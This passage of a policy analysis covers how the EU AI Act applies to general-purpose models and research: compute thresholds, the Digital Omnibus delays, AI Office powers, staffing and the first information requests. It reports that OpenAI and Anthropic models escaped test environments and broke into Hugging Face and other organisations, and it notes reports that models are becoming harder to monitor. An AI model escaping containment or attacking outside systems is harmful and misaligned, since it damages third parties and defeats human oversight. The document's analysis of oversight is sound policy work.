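The case for the threshold is mainly practical. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The European Commission considers this number reasonably easy for providers to estimate, though it calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of such thresholds, adds that the number is objective and lets regulators intervene early. Developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The white paper also argues that tests make a poor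 primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk. There is some empirical support for the proxy, since models with more training compute tend to do better on benchmarks.

The white paper accepts the objection, reported by Hovy, that more efficient training methods would soon make any fixed compute threshold outdated. But it says the European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require the Parliament to pass a new law. The Commission says it must do so when technology requires it.

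The reply is weaker than it looks, because the reasons for changing the figure conflict. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, since models below it become as capable as those that once exceeded it, while growing investment is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 projections range from about 10 to 80, but growth is rapid in every scenario. The threshold has to rise if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, and fall if it is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, which favours raising the threshold.

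Another objection is that the threshold ignores computation after training. A trained model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning at length. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible rules for this stage, finds that every existing threshold counts only training compute, and it still lists 10^25 as the EU's figure. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold, which include spending more computation on answers, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained.

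The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, as the threshold's defenders can point out. Only one of the Act's criteria for designation concerns compute, so a model that owes its abilities to long reasoning could still be designated. But the Commission, or the scientific panel that advises it, has to notice the model first, and the threshold exists largely so that they don't have to search for such models. The Commission's research arm has been examining alternatives. In October 2025 it published six studies, which according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) covered compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, among other subjects.

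The hardest objection to answer is that compute is a poor indicator of particular kinds of harm. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, discusses ESM3, a model that processes and generates protein sequences. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, well above the general-purpose criterion, but the guidelines seem to exclude it because it generates neither human language nor images or video. Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, fears that future models of this type could help someone make a virus more transmissible. By contrast, a chatbot trained with ten times the compute might only make existing knowledge easier to find.

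Hopkins proposes that the Commission either treat protein sequences as a language or declare that models trained on them are general enough to fall under the exception for models that miss the criterion. The guidelines discuss language as text and speech, so the first option would stretch them, but they already provide for the second. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further and argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk despite its lower compute. But Hopkins points out that the Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose.

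Bringing biological models under the Act would directly affect scientists, because developers often release these models openly for others to use. Hopkins expects the research exemption to protect academic work, but that protection is least certain for these open releases, because lawyers disagree about whether the exemption still applies once a model is published.

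## What enforcement and researchers' experience show so far

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which made the reach of the research exemptions a practical question. About three weeks later the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions to providers. By December the Commission was reportedly preparing proceedings against two of them over incidents during testing.

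### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties apply in stages. The table follows the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026. The deadline for older general-purpose models comes from Risto Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Uuk helped shape the Act's chapter on these models and works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

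| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
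| 2 August 2027 | Compliance of general-purpose models released before August 2025; at least one regulatory sandbox in every member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for standalone systems, for example in hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, for example surgical robots |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, according to the Parliament's research service. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.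 The Omnibus also added the ban on sexual content.

Some critics think the Omnibus changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. Others complained that the delay went too far. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Tech Policy Press published a news story headlined "EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight". Both complaints can be justified, since a postponement does not make a burdensome duty any lighter and leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

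The delay gives researchers more time but doesn't clarify how the law applies to them. The university team with the CV-screening demo would have no high-risk duties before December 2027, but no authority or court is likely to decide before then whether such a demo is on the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

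### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct faults or reduce risks. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and that refusing to provide information is itself punishable.

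A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, governs the procedure. It covers, among other things, the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and the provider's right to see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Because these steps take time, the Commission is unlikely to fine anyone soon after it opens a case.

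The AI Office's record is a poor guide to how universities would fare, because most would deal with a national authority instead. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, which would include the CV-screening demo. The Commission says effective enforcement depends on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

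### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models a document headed "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the request as less simple than its title. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office now expected providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or complied with its three chapters in another way. The code, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show compliance. Uuk reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, Meta declined, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

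Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not say which companies had received them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Two incidents soon led the AI Office to ask more specific questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, which it found insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had formally demanded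 information from both companies by 9 October. Virkkunen said that the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.

The Commission sent further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 25 November, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both, but he refused to disclose the number of incidents, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

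On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a fine.

Commentators in 2023 expected weak enforcement, and one compared it with the slow start of data protection law. The AI Office has moved faster than that, at least in asking questions. After a few months, it is clear that the Office uses its powers to obtain information and that these two companies reply, but it is too early to tell whether the Commission will fine a large provider, whether a fine would survive in court, or whether the duties make models safer.

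### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The case could also be the first test of the development-phase exemption, which applies to companies and universities alike. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

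Scannell's reading is closer to Article 2(8), under which the exemption lasts until the developer releases the model or puts it into service. A model that escapes has been neither released nor put into service, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit well either, because it covers testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack Hugging Face.

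The Commission has a better argument if the models were already on the market, because the exemption would have ended and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would apply. At least one of the OpenAI models may already have been on the market, since *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the company's flagship, Sol.

If the Commission bases its argument on the models' earlier release, the exemption for unreleased research models stays as it is, but if it bases its argument on effects outside the laboratory, a university could lose the exemption when one of its experimental models escapes from a test.

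### How many people enforce the rules

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. Stan's figure of 36 is for the unit that evaluates models, probably the AI Safety unit. The European Commission gives more than 125 for the whole office, which has six units, including one for excellence in AI and robotics. That figure was already in circulation in autumn 2025 and is probably out of date. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work* that Virkkunen gave a total of more than 140 in a parliamentary reply, with over 40 in the safety unit. The difference between 36 and "over 40" is unexplained, though vacancies or contract staff could account for it.

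The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 staff combined, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). This is the most useful figure for judging capacity because these two units are the closest to enforcement, and it is about half the office. Politis also reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in these units during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion by 38 people two days before enforcement began. These are probably the same posts, in which case many of the new staff had not yet started.

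Outside estimates of how many staff the office needs are much higher. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles, although it had no comparable law to enforce.

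Transformer attributes the slow hiring to long procedures, an EU citizenship requirement, and advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, a fraction of what leading AI companies pay. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate until the end of July 2026.

Staff numbers are only a rough measure of capacity, because 71 people can read many questionnaire replies but will find it harder to check whether the replies are true. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations say that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on compute use and evaluation results. The request is reasonable, because outside estimates of training compute are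 unreliable near the threshold.

### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent scientists could provide some of the missing expertise. The European Commission appointed them for two-year terms, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on classifying models and on evaluation methods. Most members work in universities, and no country may have more than three. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. The Commission's list of members also includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the law professor Michèle Finck, a critic of the research exemptions.

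The scientific panel can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a model it considers dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and require changes, and can lead it to designate the model as posing systemic risk. The Commission can therefore learn of dangerous models below the compute threshold. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so they add expert judgement but do not replace full-time inspectors.

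### What researchers report

There is much less evidence of researchers' experience than of enforcement. In February 2025, research software engineers, who write the programs that scientists use, discussed the Act at a workshop in Karlsruhe. Parolini (2025) reports in *Legal Matters in Research Software* that many participants gave no opinion on how the Act might affect their work, but they knew they would have to spend time finding out how far research is exempt.

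The participants were a self-selected group at a single conference, and Parolini does not claim that they were representative. The duties for general-purpose models also would not take effect for another six months. The workshop is therefore evidence of early uncertainty among people who build research software, but not of any effect of the law.

Almost 70% of those who answered also said their institution offered no training or advice on software licences, a finding that may matter more in the long run. Software licences are a much older and more familiar subject than the AI Act, and researchers without help on them are unlikely to get a careful opinion on whether uploading a model is a commercial activity. Parolini thinks support from research organisations would be "most welcome".

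Better evidence would come from surveys of AI laboratories, cases against universities, and examples of models that researchers withheld because of the Act. A lack of cases would not show that researchers are safe from the law, because the high-risk duties have not started, the AI Office has concentrated on the largest developers, and many university models are too small to count as general-purpose.

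It also would not show that the law has done no harm. A group that decides against publishing a model rarely announces the decision, and a project that a university's lawyers stop at the planning stage leaves no public record. Even a known case might not be due to the law, because laboratories also withhold models over privacy or copyright concerns, or because they plan to sell them.

One could survey researchers on whether legal advice had changed a release, and which law it concerned. One could also compare how often universities inside and outside the EU publish model weights before and after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The comparison would have to account for changes in funding and computing costs, and for universities outside the EU that the Act also covers because they place their systems on the EU market.
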